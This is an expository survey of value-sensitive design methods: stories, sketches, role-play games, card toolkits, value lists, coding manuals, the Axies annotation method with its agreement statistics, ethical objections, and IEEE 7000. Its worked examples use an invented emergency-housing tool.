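The young people's stories are shorter than Paul's and rarely look beyond a single incident. Paul's story covers several months and centers on a conflict between trust and safety that its designers could work out in advance. The young people knew things that a phone's designers could not work out, such as who is dangerous to call and what a phone looks like to a passing driver. The comparison is loose because the two projects studied different technologies, and designers and homeless young people did not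 write from the same prompt.

The Seattle study also contains some contrasts. In a story by one of the service staff, a young woman photographs a man who is harassing her and sends the picture to the police, who charge him, whereas in several of the young men's stories the police are the threat. Across all 43 stories, however, Woelfer and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups. With only two police officers and four service staff, the study was unlikely to detect any but very large differences.

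The request asked how a phone could help, which may partly explain why so many people wrote about calling for help. The young man who wrote about snitching ignored that framing, but others may have had similar doubts and not mentioned them.

### Drawing what people cannot easily say

Before they wrote their stories, the homeless young people, service staff and police officers each made value sketches by marking safe places in green and unsafe places in red on a map of the neighbourhood, once for daytime and once for night. The young people marked service agencies 32 times, 28 of them as safe. They marked bars eight times and the street of student fraternity houses four times, always as unsafe. In the discussion, one young person described waking up to find fraternity members going through his things, and getting kicked in the face when he told them to stop. Community members also valued safety,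 but they named "street kids" and "squatters" among the people who made the area feel unsafe.

Sketches can also show that people mean different things by the same word. In an earlier study, researchers asked web users to draw a secure connection. One drew information protected by encryption as it travels, and another drew a box around a particular place on the web. Both might tell an interviewer that they value security. Asking parents to draw how the housing tool produces its ranking could reveal similar misunderstandings before anybody interprets their answers.

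Sketches are hard to interpret without an explanation, and the person may not want to give one. Three participants in Seattle marked ordinary-looking places as safe or unsafe without saying why. The researchers suspected that something had happened at those places, but thought that pressing for details might stop people from saying anything. One young person told them, "Letting people know where I feel safe, makes me feel less safe."

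The researchers could ask about such things partly because they had volunteered at a community technology centre and the young people trusted them. A design team under time pressure would not have that advantage. The researchers recruited the young people through a local agency and met them at a drop-in centre, which could have discouraged complaints about service staff, although a few participants complained anyway.

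### Prototypes, cards and co-design

A prototype gives people something to react to before a technology exists. Friedman and colleagues describe a project on protecting pacemakers and other heart implants from attackers while still letting doctors reach the device in an emergency. The researchers showed patients models of possible solutions, including a bracelet engraved with the device's password, a barcode tattoo and a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. They kept the models crude to suggest that the designs could still change. Patients probably find it easier to say what they think of getting a tattoo than of the balance between security and access. The researchers then used the patients' objections to help rule out options, through a method called value dams and flows.

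Crude models work better for bracelets than for AI. A patient can see roughly what a bracelet will do, but a paper mock-up of the housing tool shows only one ranking, not how often the tool will be wrong or for whom. Researchers can make a mock-up seem more alive with the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the machine. In one study, researchers used it to let children play noughts and crosses with an animated character, then asked them whether such a character deserves moral consideration. But a hidden person tends to make human mistakes, so participants may still not see the errors a real system would make.

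Envisioning Cards are a set of 32 cards for workshops. Each has a title and a picture on one side, and a theme and a short design exercise on the other. They cover stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (what happens when a technology becomes widespread). A card about time might prompt the housing team to ask how the tool will affect schools after five years of moving children between them. The team might then add a stakeholder or change the design.

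In co-design, participants make the design themselves. In a follow-up to the Seattle study, homeless young people, service staff and police officers used paper and clay to build a phone that would help keep a homeless young person safe. After making a first version, each participant chose one of 11 stories from the earlier study and reconsidered their phone in light of it. They wrote down what they would change, or why the phone could stay as it was. The researchers also used an Envisioning Card as a prompt. This exercise requires a police officer to test a design against somebody else's experience, which an interview about the officer's own views would not.

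The prompts also limit which concerns come up, because someone chose the 11 stories and the 32 cards in advance. Friedman and colleagues describe a similar problem with ready-made lists of values. These lists help designers start quickly and justify spending time on values at all, but they are always incomplete, and people can misuse them to favour the listed values over others that matter as much. Letting participants explain why a design needs no change lets them resist a prompt, but it doesn't help them raise a concern that none of the prompts mention.

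### Playing through a dilemma

In *Beyond Value Elicitation*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) used a role-playing game to try to get closer to real decisions. Ten people aged 21 to 66, split into two groups, played themselves in a story about an online scam. A researcher acted as game master, describing the scenes, playing the other characters and deciding what happened next. The game had eight dilemmas about digital privacy and a final scene. In one dilemma, a building's concierge asks for help with setting up an email account and staying safe online. The players must decide whether to spend time helping him, without knowing that he has a useful lead.

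The players kept diaries of their choices, their reasons and their disagreements with the group. They could consult ChatGPT during the game, and afterwards they discussed how the game compared with their own lives. The researchers organized this material into tables and gave them to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, along with background on the game and on anthropology. They instructed the model to write a profile of each player as an anthropologist would, describing how the person handles privacy in different situations rather than listing values or assigning scores.

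One profile describes a player who knew that sharing an email address was risky but gave in when the others insisted, and later partly blamed them. Another player refused to report the scam to the police because an institution had let them down before. A questionnaire that recorded privacy as important to both players would have missed the group pressure and the distrust, either of which could affect how they use a real system.

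To check the profiles, the researchers gave the players ten new yes-or-no questions a few days later, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café to get a discount. The model predicted 81 percent of the answers correctly. Without the anthropological material and instructions, it got 68 percent right. With only the tables of player data and no background on the game, it got 51 percent, about the same as guessing at random.

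The improvement suggests that the model used the players' data better when it had more guidance, but the test covered only about 100 answers from ten people on one subject. GPT had also helped to write the new questions, using the game's scenarios as a guide, so they were probably quite similar to what the players had already faced. All three set-ups used the same model, and a comparison with a simpler method, such as predicting the most cautious answer for everybody, would be useful. The model can also correctly predict that someone will refuse an offer but be wrong about the reason, and a designer needs to know the reason.

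The researchers also checked the predictions against what people said they would do, so the study compares two kinds of hypothetical behaviour. Games give players additional motives. One player gave away an email address mainly to find out what would happen next, and another withdrew early because the story was too much like a scam they had experienced.

Misjudged expertise was also a problem. A player with a background in law enforcement sounded confident and influenced the group, but deferred to the others when the situation was uncertain, so the game never tested the player's knowledge. In the questionnaire, this player was willing to scan an unverified QR code. Even with full guidance, the model got only six of the player's ten answers right.

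The game takes a lot of work to run. One group played for just over two hours and the other for almost an hour and a half, and the same researcher had to keep the story consistent and draw out quieter players in both. That researcher was also the observer, and so may have influenced both the sessions and the notes on them. De Ninno and colleagues suggest that language models could take over some of this work, and developers of general-purpose models have already begun to use chatbots as interviewers.

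### Setting values beside harms

Designers of AI often make their main decisions in the first brainstorming sessions, before anyone has interviewed a stakeholder. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, built a set of materials for that stage. A small library explains eight things AI can do, such as detecting or forecasting, with examples. The set also has 24 cards, 14 naming values a design should promote and 10 naming values it should protect from harm. Designers can choose two cards as the axes of a map and place their ideas on it to see each idea's trade-offs.

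The first version was a website that asked designers to rate their ideas on each value from one to seven. Thirty designers watched videos of it and gave it 6.47 out of 7 for usefulness, but 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Many did not want to leave the software they already used, and 21 objected to rating their ideas this way. "What's the difference between a 5 and a 6 on Trust?" one asked. The team removed the ratings, added the map and moved the tool into an online whiteboard that designers commonly use.

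Twelve designers then spent about 45 minutes each using the new version to invent an AI product, either for students' wellbeing or for connecting people in cities. One had sketched a system that suggests a break when it detects stress. Placing the autonomy card beside another card made the designer realize that the system was taking a decision away from the student, so they restructured the whole idea. Another had designed a personalized neighbourhood feed for each resident, then worried that neighbours would no longer see the same neighbourhood and added a shared feed.

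Designers who picked up the harm cards in the first ten minutes changed the core of their idea 3.26 times on average, against 1.84 for those who picked them up later. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues take this as a sign that timing matters. But the designers seem to have chosen when to pick up the cards, and a designer who worries about harm may both do so sooner and revise more. Nobody did the task without the toolkit, so the study cannot show how much designers would have revised without it. Also, if each designer made a whole number of changes, no group of 12 or fewer can average either 3.26 or 1.84, so either the researchers counted in some other way or the figures contain an error.

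The team kept generative AI out of the toolkit because designers might rely on it to determine which problems and harms matter. Many designers already use such tools at this stage. Sinlapanuntakul and Xue (2026) had 18 designers develop ideas for AI products using generative AI, and found value tensions involving the tool and the designer as well as the product. A team that brainstorms the housing tool with a chatbot would therefore need to check whether each value on its list came from the families, the designers or the chatbot.

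Even without a chatbot, the cards cannot bring in the families' views. All the participants in both studies were designers. A designer who thinks of a student when reading the autonomy card is still imagining that student, much as the parents in the phone study imagined another family. The cards may help a team decide what to ask in its first interviews, but the team still has to conduct those interviews.

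## Building the list of values

After its interviews, a team has pages of comments on topics such as teachers, bus journeys and hotel rooms, but no list of values. It can take an existing list and look for those values in what people said, or it can start from the answers and name the values itself.

### Starting from a prepared list

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's influential list has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with values that express related motives, such as conformity and tradition, next to each other, and values that tend to conflict, such as conformity and self-direction, on opposite sides. The values are meant to apply in any context.

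Friedman and colleagues' early chapter on value-sensitive design (VSD) lists thirteen values that often matter in the design of computer systems. Eight of them are common in law and ethics: privacy, property, autonomy, informed consent, trust, accountability, human welfare and freedom from bias. The other five are courtesy, calmness, identity, environmental sustainability and universal usability, which means that everyone can use the system.

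Once designers have written down the benefits and harms for each stakeholder, a prepared list can help them identify the values at stake. In their survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues note that the value is sometimes obvious, as when the harm is an invasion of privacy. Other cases are harder. A robot that keeps someone company may improve that person's psychological welfare, but it can also raise questions of accountability, identity and moral personhood, which a designer without a list might miss.

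Named values also suit surveys, because researchers can put the same question to everyone and compare the answers with those from another survey. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) studied system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a language model and that take precedence over what users type. They sorted the contents of real system prompts into topics, then surveyed 109 people, asking among other things which values they wanted to guide the design of such prompts. Privacy protection and freedom from bias, both on VSD's list, ranked highest.

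Respondents can choose the same value but want different things. Someone who puts privacy first might want the chatbot to forget the conversation, or might only want the company not to sell it. A developer who has to write the prompt needs to know which of these the respondent means.

General values can also hide the conflict a designer most needs to see. In the emergency housing example, keeping a child at the same school and getting a room tomorrow could each count as security on Schwartz's list and as human welfare on VSD's. If a parent were torn between the two, both options would then count as security, and no weighting of Schwartz's ten values could record which one the parent preferred.

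Researchers sympathetic to VSD have criticized its use of lists. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche argued in 2009 that designers should start with the values people express in their own lives, not with a classification that directs attention to the values it contains. Borning had co-written the chapter with the thirteen values, but in 2012 he and Muller argued that VSD should temper its position on universal values and put its lists in context. They also wanted published studies to give participants a stronger voice and make it clearer who the researchers were.

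Borning also co-wrote the 2017 survey, in which Friedman and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend supplementing any list, which is bound to be incomplete, with stories, sketches and interviews. They also take up the request that researchers describe themselves, and reprint an example from a project on the Rwanda tribunal. The project team listed its members' professions and countries, and named its local partner, a Quaker-based organization that runs workshops for survivors and perpetrators. It also stated that it was independent of the Rwandan government, the tribunal and the United Nations. Readers can use such a statement to judge what the team might have overlooked.

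Prepared lists can still be defended because someone who builds a list from interviews also has ideas about which values matter, and those ideas will affect what they hear. A published list at least lets others see such assumptions and object to them.

### Turning answers into categories

VSD researchers usually build a list of values from what people say by using a coding manual, a set of categories for sorting answers. They develop the categories partly from the data and partly from their own analysis of the subject. Each category has a label, a definition and typically up to three sample answers, and broad categories are divided into narrower ones.

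Friedman and colleagues quote from a 36-page manual for a study of webcams in a public plaza. Its privacy category covers several claims. One person objected to exposing "personal thoughts and feelings". Another saw no reason anybody would need the information, which the manual treats as a question of legitimate use. A third had no objection as long as the camera did not capture individuals, which is a claim about anonymity. The manual also has a category for property, because one participant felt they had something like a property right in their own image. A researcher looking only for privacy concerns would probably have filed that answer under privacy.

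Part of a manual for the housing tool might look like this, using the invented interview with a parent from the previous section:

| Category | Definition in this context | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stability at school | The child keeps the people and routines he or she depends on | "It would be his third school in two years" |
| Predictability | The family knows when the wait will end | "I'd wait, if someone promised me it wouldn't turn into two months" |
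| Parent's work | The parent can get to work on time | "Any longer and I'd be late for work" |
| Privacy: legitimate use | Officials use a record only for a purpose that requires it | "that's nobody's business here" |

A value's definition matters more than its label. Suppose the list already includes "stability at school", and another parent says that her daughter could change schools but must stay near her grandmother. The coder must either widen the category to "stability" or add a new one. If the coder widens it, the tool may later treat a place near the grandmother and a place near the school as equally good for every child.

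Friedman and colleagues suggest giving each value a working definition of a few sentences, because designers will struggle to apply a book-length discussion. They also advise teams to distinguish between the values a project has publicly committed to, the designers' own values, and the stakeholders' values. The designers of UrbanSim, a land use simulation, personally leaned towards protecting the environment, but the project had committed to treating environmental and economic concerns even-handedly. They scheduled regular design reviews to check that they were doing so.

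Coding takes a lot of work. The same research group's coding manual for what owners of robotic dogs wrote in online chatrooms is 61 pages long. A small team can code a few dozen interviews, but a government consultation may bring in tens of thousands of comments.

### How Axies works

*What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2022) introduces Axies (from the Greek word for values), a method for collections of that size. A small group of people reads a sample of the comments and names the values behind them, while software chooses which comments to show them next.

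The aim is a list of context-specific values, which Liscio and colleagues define as values that apply in a context and are defined for that context. For information sharing on social media, for instance, privacy is relevant and can mean control over who collects and passes on one's information, while physical health is probably irrelevant. In a debate on energy policy, they would ask people to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence. They expect this choice to be easier for the public, and more useful to officials, than one between security and self-direction.

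The researchers tested Axies on two Dutch consultations from spring 2020. One asked people across the country which Covid-19 restrictions to lift, and the other asked residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a northern municipality, about its future energy policy. Participants saw a set of policy options and their effects, chose a combination within the government's constraints, and could explain their choices. After cleaning, the explanations provided 59,461 opinions on Covid-19 and 3,221 on energy. Not all the annotators knew Dutch, so the researchers machine-translated the opinions into English.

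An annotator might see the comment "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona" and add the value "mental health", with "loneliness" as a keyword. The software then needs to know how close this value is to the comments nobody has read. It uses a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn each text into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For a value v with the name n and keywords k₁ to kₘ, it computes

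M(v) = [M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)] / ‖M(n) + M(k₁) + … + M(kₘ)‖

Here M(n) is the vector of the name, and double bars stand for a vector's length. The software adds the vectors of the name and keywords, then scales the sum to a length of one. It measures the similarity between a value and an opinion by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

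Annotators add keywords to move a value's vector towards what the value means in a particular context. Suppose the name "stability" has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and the keyword "teacher" has the vector (1, 0). Their sum is (1.6, 0.8), which has a length of about 1.79. Dividing by this length gives the value's vector, (0.89, 0.45). A comment about a teacher, with the vector (1, 0), has a similarity of 0.6 to the name alone and 0.89 to the value with the keyword added.

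The software chooses the next comment using farthest-first traversal, a technique that picks the opinion that differs most from those the group has already seen and from the values this annotator has already named. If the annotators of a housing consultation had read many complaints about slow offers, the next comment would probably concern something else, perhaps a family that cannot take its dog. The software runs one selection process for the whole group so that the annotators read different comments.

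After each comment, the annotator can add a value, change the name or keywords of an existing one, or move on. The software suggests five related words as keywords for each new value. Liscio and colleagues advise annotators to stop when several new comments in a row have led to no changes in their list, and a chart of each annotator's recent actions helps them judge when this has happened. Annotators who are unsure how to define a value can ask for comments close to it.

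The annotators do this separately, then meet to merge their lists. One group began with 35 values for Covid-19, which makes 595 possible pairs, so the software shows the most similar pair first. The people who named the two values explain what they meant and can look up the comments that prompted them. The group then merges the pair, rewords one or both values, or leaves both unchanged, in which case the software does not show that pair again.

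The group decides when to stop merging. It then checks each value against five of the six features that Schwartz considers typical of values. It leaves out the sixth, that values transcend contexts, because Axies is meant for identifying values that may apply only in some contexts. Finally, the annotators write a defining goal for each value, stating what someone who holds it wants.

### Two groups, two lists

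Four graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers, all working on topics related to values, tested the method in two groups of three. Each person spent a little over an hour on average reading comments for each context, and each merging session took 105 to 120 minutes. Annotators differed widely in how many values they named. In the energy consultation, one named six and another 19. Merging then cut each group's combined list to about a third of its length.

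| Context | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 measures | Autonomy, being social, care, control, economic prosperity, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, safety, well-being | Acceptance of misbehaviour, autonomy, belonging to a group, conformity, economic security, equality, mental health, pleasure, safety and health |
| Energy policy | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organizational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

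Both groups listed autonomy as a value for Covid-19. One defined it as determining for yourself what you do and are allowed to do, and the other added taking responsibility for your actions. A citizen who wanted the rules lifted and one who wanted to be trusted to follow them might both choose autonomy, and only the longer definition includes anything that might distinguish them.

The two groups also disagreed about keywords, which Liscio prints in full in his thesis. Both listed the RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, but one placed it under feasibility, next to "statistics" and "science", and the other under conformity, next to "rules" and "fines". Citizens may have mentioned the institute for both reasons, but each list records only one.

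Some entries are only loosely values. Group 2 defined "acceptance of misbehaviour" as accepting that people might not follow the measures, which may be as much a belief about how others will act as something the writer cares about. "Inevitability" and "effectiveness" raise similar doubts. A policymaker would want to know that people expect a rule to fail, but it is unclear how to weigh that expectation against a value such as mental health.

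### How the lists compared with Schwartz's

Liscio and colleagues first tested whether the new values were more specific to their contexts. They asked two policy experts, both graduate students who had worked on these consultations, to rate all 57 values from the four new lists and Schwartz's. For each value, the experts said how strongly they agreed that knowing citizens' preferences about it would help them make policy on Covid-19, and then on energy. The experts did not know which list each value came from.

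The values from each consultation scored significantly higher for their own context than Schwartz's values or those from the other consultation, and the differences were large. There were exceptions. Group 1's Covid-19 value of control, meaning having and respecting rules to stop the disease, scored below the midpoint for Covid-19 but above it for energy, and fairness scored well for both.

The experts rated usefulness, not specificity. The two can differ, since a general value could be useful in many contexts and a highly specific one could be useless. Usefulness is what matters to a policymaker, so the ratings still support the new lists, though they come from only two people with similar backgrounds.

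For the other tests, the researchers recruited workers through an online platform. Of the 115 who finished, 72 passed enough attention checks to be included. Each worker used one list, rated how clear its values were and how easy pairs of them were to tell apart, then marked which values they found in a set of opinions. For each list, three workers judged each of 100 opinions per context.

Schwartz's list was the clearest, though the difference was significant only against the energy values, not the Covid-19 ones. Liscio and colleagues attribute its clarity to years of refinement. The least clear value was distrust, which one group had defined as the view that governments and large companies should not solve problems for citizens. Workers had about as much trouble telling values apart on the new lists as on Schwartz's, where conformity and tradition averaged only 1.67 out of 5 for distinctness.

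The new lists did better when workers applied them to real opinions. The agreement figures below are Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The averages are calculated from the results for individual values in Liscio's thesis, where a kappa of 0.2 or more counts as at least fair agreement.

| List | Number of values | Mean clarity (1 to 5) | Annotations on 100 opinions | Mean kappa | Values with at least fair agreement |
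|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19, group 1 | 11 | 4.47 | 238 | 0.13 | 3 |
| Covid-19, group 2 | 9 | 4.34 | 172 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Energy, group 1 | 14 | 3.95 | 149 | 0.16 | 5 |
| Energy, group 2 | 13 | 4.29 | 183 | 0.23 | 8 |
| Schwartz, used on Covid-19 | 10 | 4.58 | 113 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Schwartz, used on energy | 10 | 4.58 | 90 | 0.10 | 2 |

People found Schwartz's definitions clear on their own but disagreed about where to apply them. Someone who writes that the economy must keep going may be expressing security, achievement or neither. "Economic security" is less ambiguous, and agreement on it reached a kappa of 0.63.

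The comparison favours the new lists in one respect: annotators built them from the same collections that supplied the test opinions, so they should fit those opinions better than a general list of values would. The experiments do not test whether the new lists would fit a later consultation, or whether citizens find it easier to choose between context-specific values, as Liscio and colleagues expect.

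Even in the new lists, 26 of the 47 values had poor agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, can be this low when raw agreement is high. If two workers each apply "fairness" to one opinion in ten at random, they will still agree on 82 percent of opinions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly that fairness is absent. If two workers who apply the label that often actually agree on 85 percent, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

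People agreed mostly on concrete values. Landscape preservation scored 0.63, economic prosperity 0.53 and mental health 0.51. Fairness scored 0.14 on both lists that included it, equality 0.08 and distributional justice slightly below zero. Agreement on autonomy was no better than chance on either Covid-19 list. Freedom was an exception, scoring 0.34 in the energy debate. Some values came up too rarely for a reliable estimate, but readers mostly could not identify moral values consistently in other people's words, which is a problem for anyone who uses VSD's definition of a value, with its emphasis on ethics and morality.

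### Would another group build the same list?

Liscio and colleagues also examined whether the list of values depended on who made it. They compared the two groups' lists using the opinions that the workers had marked. If two values from different lists applied to the same opinions, they probably meant something similar. The researchers measured this overlap with Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of opinions marked with both values by the number marked with either. An opinion counted as marked with a value if at least two of its three readers had chosen that value.

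Suppose two groups build lists of values for the housing tool. Readers mark one group's "stability" on comments 2, 5, 7 and 9, and the other group's "schooling" on comments 5, 7 and 11. Two of the five comments marked with either value are marked with both, so the values' similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. The values overlap, but some families mean something by stability that has nothing to do with school.

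For each context, every value on one group's list overlapped at least partly with a value on the other's. Economic prosperity matched economic security. "Planning for rainy days" matched "technical reliability", and both concern energy supply when something unforeseen happens. Fairness on one group's list corresponded to two values on the other's, equal opportunities and regional benefits. The researchers conclude that the lists differ but are consistent, and that no value belongs to one group alone.

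The matched pairs make sense, but overlap of any size is a weak test because a single shared opinion is enough to pass it. Two unrelated values that each applied to 20 of the 100 opinions would share four on average by chance, a similarity of 4/36, or 0.11. Schwartz's list nearly passes the same test. Each of its ten values overlapped with at least one value on each of the four new lists, except that conformity had no overlap with one of the energy lists. Liscio and colleagues describe those overlaps as weak and acknowledge that they could not test consistency statistically. It would help to know how similar two lists must be for a policymaker to reach the same decision from either.

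### What the annotators could miss

The citizens took part in Axies only through what they had written. None of them saw the list or had a chance to correct it. For example, the group called one value "distrust". Its keywords include complaints about money and "many beautiful words, few deeds", but its definition is about who should solve local problems. Residents who wanted to run their own energy supply might have called it self-reliance. Many of them would probably give "distrust" no weight if the municipality later asked how much it should have.

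The annotators also read only a small part of what people wrote. At one comment every 30 seconds, a group of three would have read roughly 415 of the 59,461 opinions on Covid-19, or 0.7 percent. Choosing distant comments helps such a small sample cover more subjects and could bring in a concern that only a few people raised. It could also fill the sample with jokes and garbled sentences, since these are unlike the other comments. Liscio and colleagues did not compare Axies with the same procedure without the software, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed.

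Translation probably caused some of the garbling. The keywords include "mouth caps", meaning face masks, and "working black", apparently a literal translation of the Dutch for undeclared work. An annotator who knows Dutch will understand both, but Sentence-BERT, which processes the English text, may well place "working black" far from "undeclared work" and so misidentify the comments closest to it.

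All six annotators and both policy experts were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35 years old. The Covid-19 comments came from a much wider public and dealt with matters such as visits to nursing homes. Two groups of young researchers might agree because they overlook the same values. The 72 crowd workers had more varied backgrounds, though most were from Europe, and their task was to apply the lists, not to add to them.

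The list is also limited to values found in the comments collected. Liscio and colleagues point out that values drawn from residents' opinions may not suit healthcare workers, whom they would treat as a separate context. People who never answered the consultation, or who chose options without explaining their choices, contributed nothing to the list.

### Using language models to read the comments

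A current language model could read all 59,461 opinions and propose a value for each, which would remove the need for a small sample. Researchers had automated parts of this work well before Axies. Liscio and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which values drawn from free text, such as Facebook posts, predicted people's behaviour better than their answers to questionnaires such as Schwartz's, which is a good reason to look at what people write unprompted. But most of the tools Liscio and colleagues review sort text using a general list of values fixed in advance, so they miss any value the list omits. Moral values are also hard to extract automatically because they are often only implicit in language.

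A model's accuracy at this task is hard to measure because accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with. The majority view of several human readers would work fairly well as that answer for landscape preservation, but less well for fairness, where readers agreed barely more often than chance. A different three readers could easily produce a different majority, so a model could be marked wrong for a reasonable interpretation. Accuracy can also mislead when a value is rare. If only one opinion in twenty expresses a value, a model that never identifies it will still be right 95 percent of the time. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the agreement between human readers and the frequency of each value.

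A model could also be consistently wrong. If it always classifies a mention of the public health institute as a wish to obey authority, repeated runs will give the same result, and all of them will miss the citizens who mentioned the institute because they trusted its science. When human readers disagree about such comments, they at least show that the comments are ambiguous.

One way to combine the two would be to have a model label every comment in the collection using each group's definitions, then pick out the comments where the labels differ. Researchers could take those comments and the draft list back to some of the 1,376 residents who answered the energy consultation, and ask what they had meant and what the list was missing.

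## Deciding which values count and turning them into requirements

A list built from what people say can include values that a system should not serve. Suppose the council behind the emergency housing tool also consults residents near the places it rents, and many write that they do not want homeless families next door. An annotator might add "quiet neighbourhood" to the list because people value it, but that doesn't mean the tool should give it any weight.

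In 2011, Manders-Huits objected that value sensitive design (VSD) risks the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what ought to be from what is, when designers base moral decisions on empirical findings, as Cociancig and Heuer (2026) recount in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*. An interview can show that people hold a value, but not that designers should respect it. Designers may also need to respect values that nobody mentions. If the tool treated families differently by ethnic origin, no single family could see it and perhaps none would bring it up, but the designers should still prevent it.

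VSD's definition of a value emphasizes ethics and morality, which excludes some preferences but doesn't specify which ones. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* criticizes some authors for counting morning tea and a walk in the woods as values. It recommends looking from the start for moral values, meaning those that override others, and considering the rest only in trade-offs, alongside matters such as cost. This distinction can be hard for an outsider to make, because for someone in a nursing home, making her own morning tea may be most of the independence she has left.

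### Replies to the objection

Jacobs and Huldtgren reply that designers should add an explicit ethical theory to VSD. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* uses the capability approach, which judges how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be. On that theory, schooling deserves weight because a child who keeps changing schools loses chances to learn and make friends. Granting the residents' wish to live apart from homeless families would not protect any comparable opportunity.

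The designers still have to choose a theory. A utilitarian would give the residents' annoyance some weight, though perhaps not much, while someone who thinks in terms of duties might refuse to count it at all. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a structured review, notes that one proposal to rely on ethical theories leaves designers to decide which to apply. VSD's founders avoided committing to a theory because they considered moral debate "rife with disagreement". Researchers who apply VSD to AI have mostly done the same. Of the 37 studies that Cociancig and Heuer reviewed, only two derived their values from an explicit ethical theory.

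JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves proposed in 2015 that designers treat values as hypotheses. On this view, a value is a proposal about what a situation needs, and people test it by acting on it. The housing team might assume that stability means staying at the same school, run the tool that way for three months, and then ask how the children are doing. The team could learn that some children needed their grandmother more than their school. But it needs a standard for "doing well" before it can interpret the result, and that standard is itself a value. The families also suffer the consequences if the hypothesis is wrong.

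A third reply relies on fair procedure. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* combines the capability approach with procedural ethics, in which a decision gets its authority from how people reached it. If everyone affected has had a fair hearing and the reasons are public, those who lose still have grounds to accept the outcome. This suits a council, which answers to people who disagree about ethics. But Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) identify limits to how far VSD can justify the binding decisions governments make before deploying data-sharing systems, so a council could not justify such a decision simply by citing its VSD project.

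Even so, a fair procedure can produce an unfair result. Residents near the rented places outnumber homeless families, so a well-run consultation might favour the residents. *What is Design for Values?* describes the Delft Design for Values approach, which distinguishes social acceptance from moral acceptability and expects designers to examine whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable. Anyone who insists that the families get an equal hearing relies on a moral principle, so the procedural reply needs at least a little moral theory.

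A team can combine these replies. The housing team could reject the residents' wish on principle, let families and caseworkers settle how to weigh speed against schooling, and revise the result after a trial. Most of the disagreement would then be about which questions the team should settle on principle and which it should leave to a procedure.

### Separating the sources of values

A team needs to know where a value came from to judge whether it belongs in the design. Value source analysis, a method from value-sensitive design, distinguishes the values of the project, the designers and the stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues note that project values often come from a public process or the terms of a grant, and that they can later serve as criteria for evaluating the system. Designers do not have to build every value they hold into every project.

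UrbanSim shows why the distinction matters. Its designers were environmentally minded but had promised to be even-handed, and its stakeholders held strong, conflicting views about land use. A team in that position could easily write detailed measures of lost wetland and crude measures of lost jobs without intending to take sides. Design reviews gave the UrbanSim team a chance to notice this kind of imbalance.

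A value source analysis for the housing tool might look like this:

| Value | Project commitment | Designers | Stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of placement | Yes, the council promised it | Yes | Parents |
| Low cost per night | Yes, a condition of funding | No | Some taxpayers |
| Stability at school | No | Yes | Parents, teachers |
| Quiet neighbourhood | No | No | Some residents |

The council never committed to stability at school. Designers who want to include it should ask the council to adopt it, or show that it comes from the parents and not only from the designers. The row on cost shows the limit of the method. A commitment does not justify a value either, because a funder can commit a project to saving money in ways that harm children.

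### Value-based engineering and IEEE 7000

Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, describe a procedure companies can use to get from ethical questions to system requirements. Spiekermann wrote the initial drafts of IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021 after five years of work. The article presents the two researchers' own version of the standard's process, with some different vocabulary.

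They illustrate it with a telemedicine start-up. Patients would talk by video to a general practitioner, who could write prescriptions and sick notes but would mainly refer them to a specialist whom other doctors rated highly.

The team first describes the planned system and its surroundings, including outside suppliers. The start-up wanted to use another company's video software and store health data in the cloud. Patients would blame the start-up for a leak wherever it happened, so it had to find out how much it could monitor and influence its suppliers' practices. The team then lists stakeholders. The start-up's list had 20, including students who might want a sick note on the day of an exam and young doctors who lacked the reputation to be rated well.

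Representatives of these stakeholders then answer questions drawn from different ethical theories, paraphrased here:

1. What good and bad consequences could the system have for direct and indirect stakeholders? (utilitarianism)
2. If many people used it, how might it damage their character, and which vices might it encourage? (virtue ethics)
3. Which of these values matter so much to you that you would want a universal law to protect them? (duty ethics)
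4. What would an ethical tradition from the region where the system will operate add?

The telemedicine team used only the first three. The company had anticipated 12 values in its business plan, such as efficiency, convenience and flexibility. The stakeholder representatives came up with 467 possible effects on values, 253 positive and 214 negative. The utilitarian question produced the most ideas, and the question about character produced the most original ones. Doctors who rate each other might become competitive, greedy or dishonest, and patients might lie on video to get a sick note.

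Next, a "value expert" groups the effects under core values. *Ethics and Values in Design* mentions a similar role, the "values advocate", who discovers values and deliberately builds them into a design. The expert needed several days to reduce the 467 effects to 14 core values. The business plan had 12, so the company gained mostly by learning more about each value. In the plan, the company had assumed that specialist referrals would improve patients' health. The stakeholders thought this would happen only if doctors kept giving honest recommendations, which the rating system might discourage.

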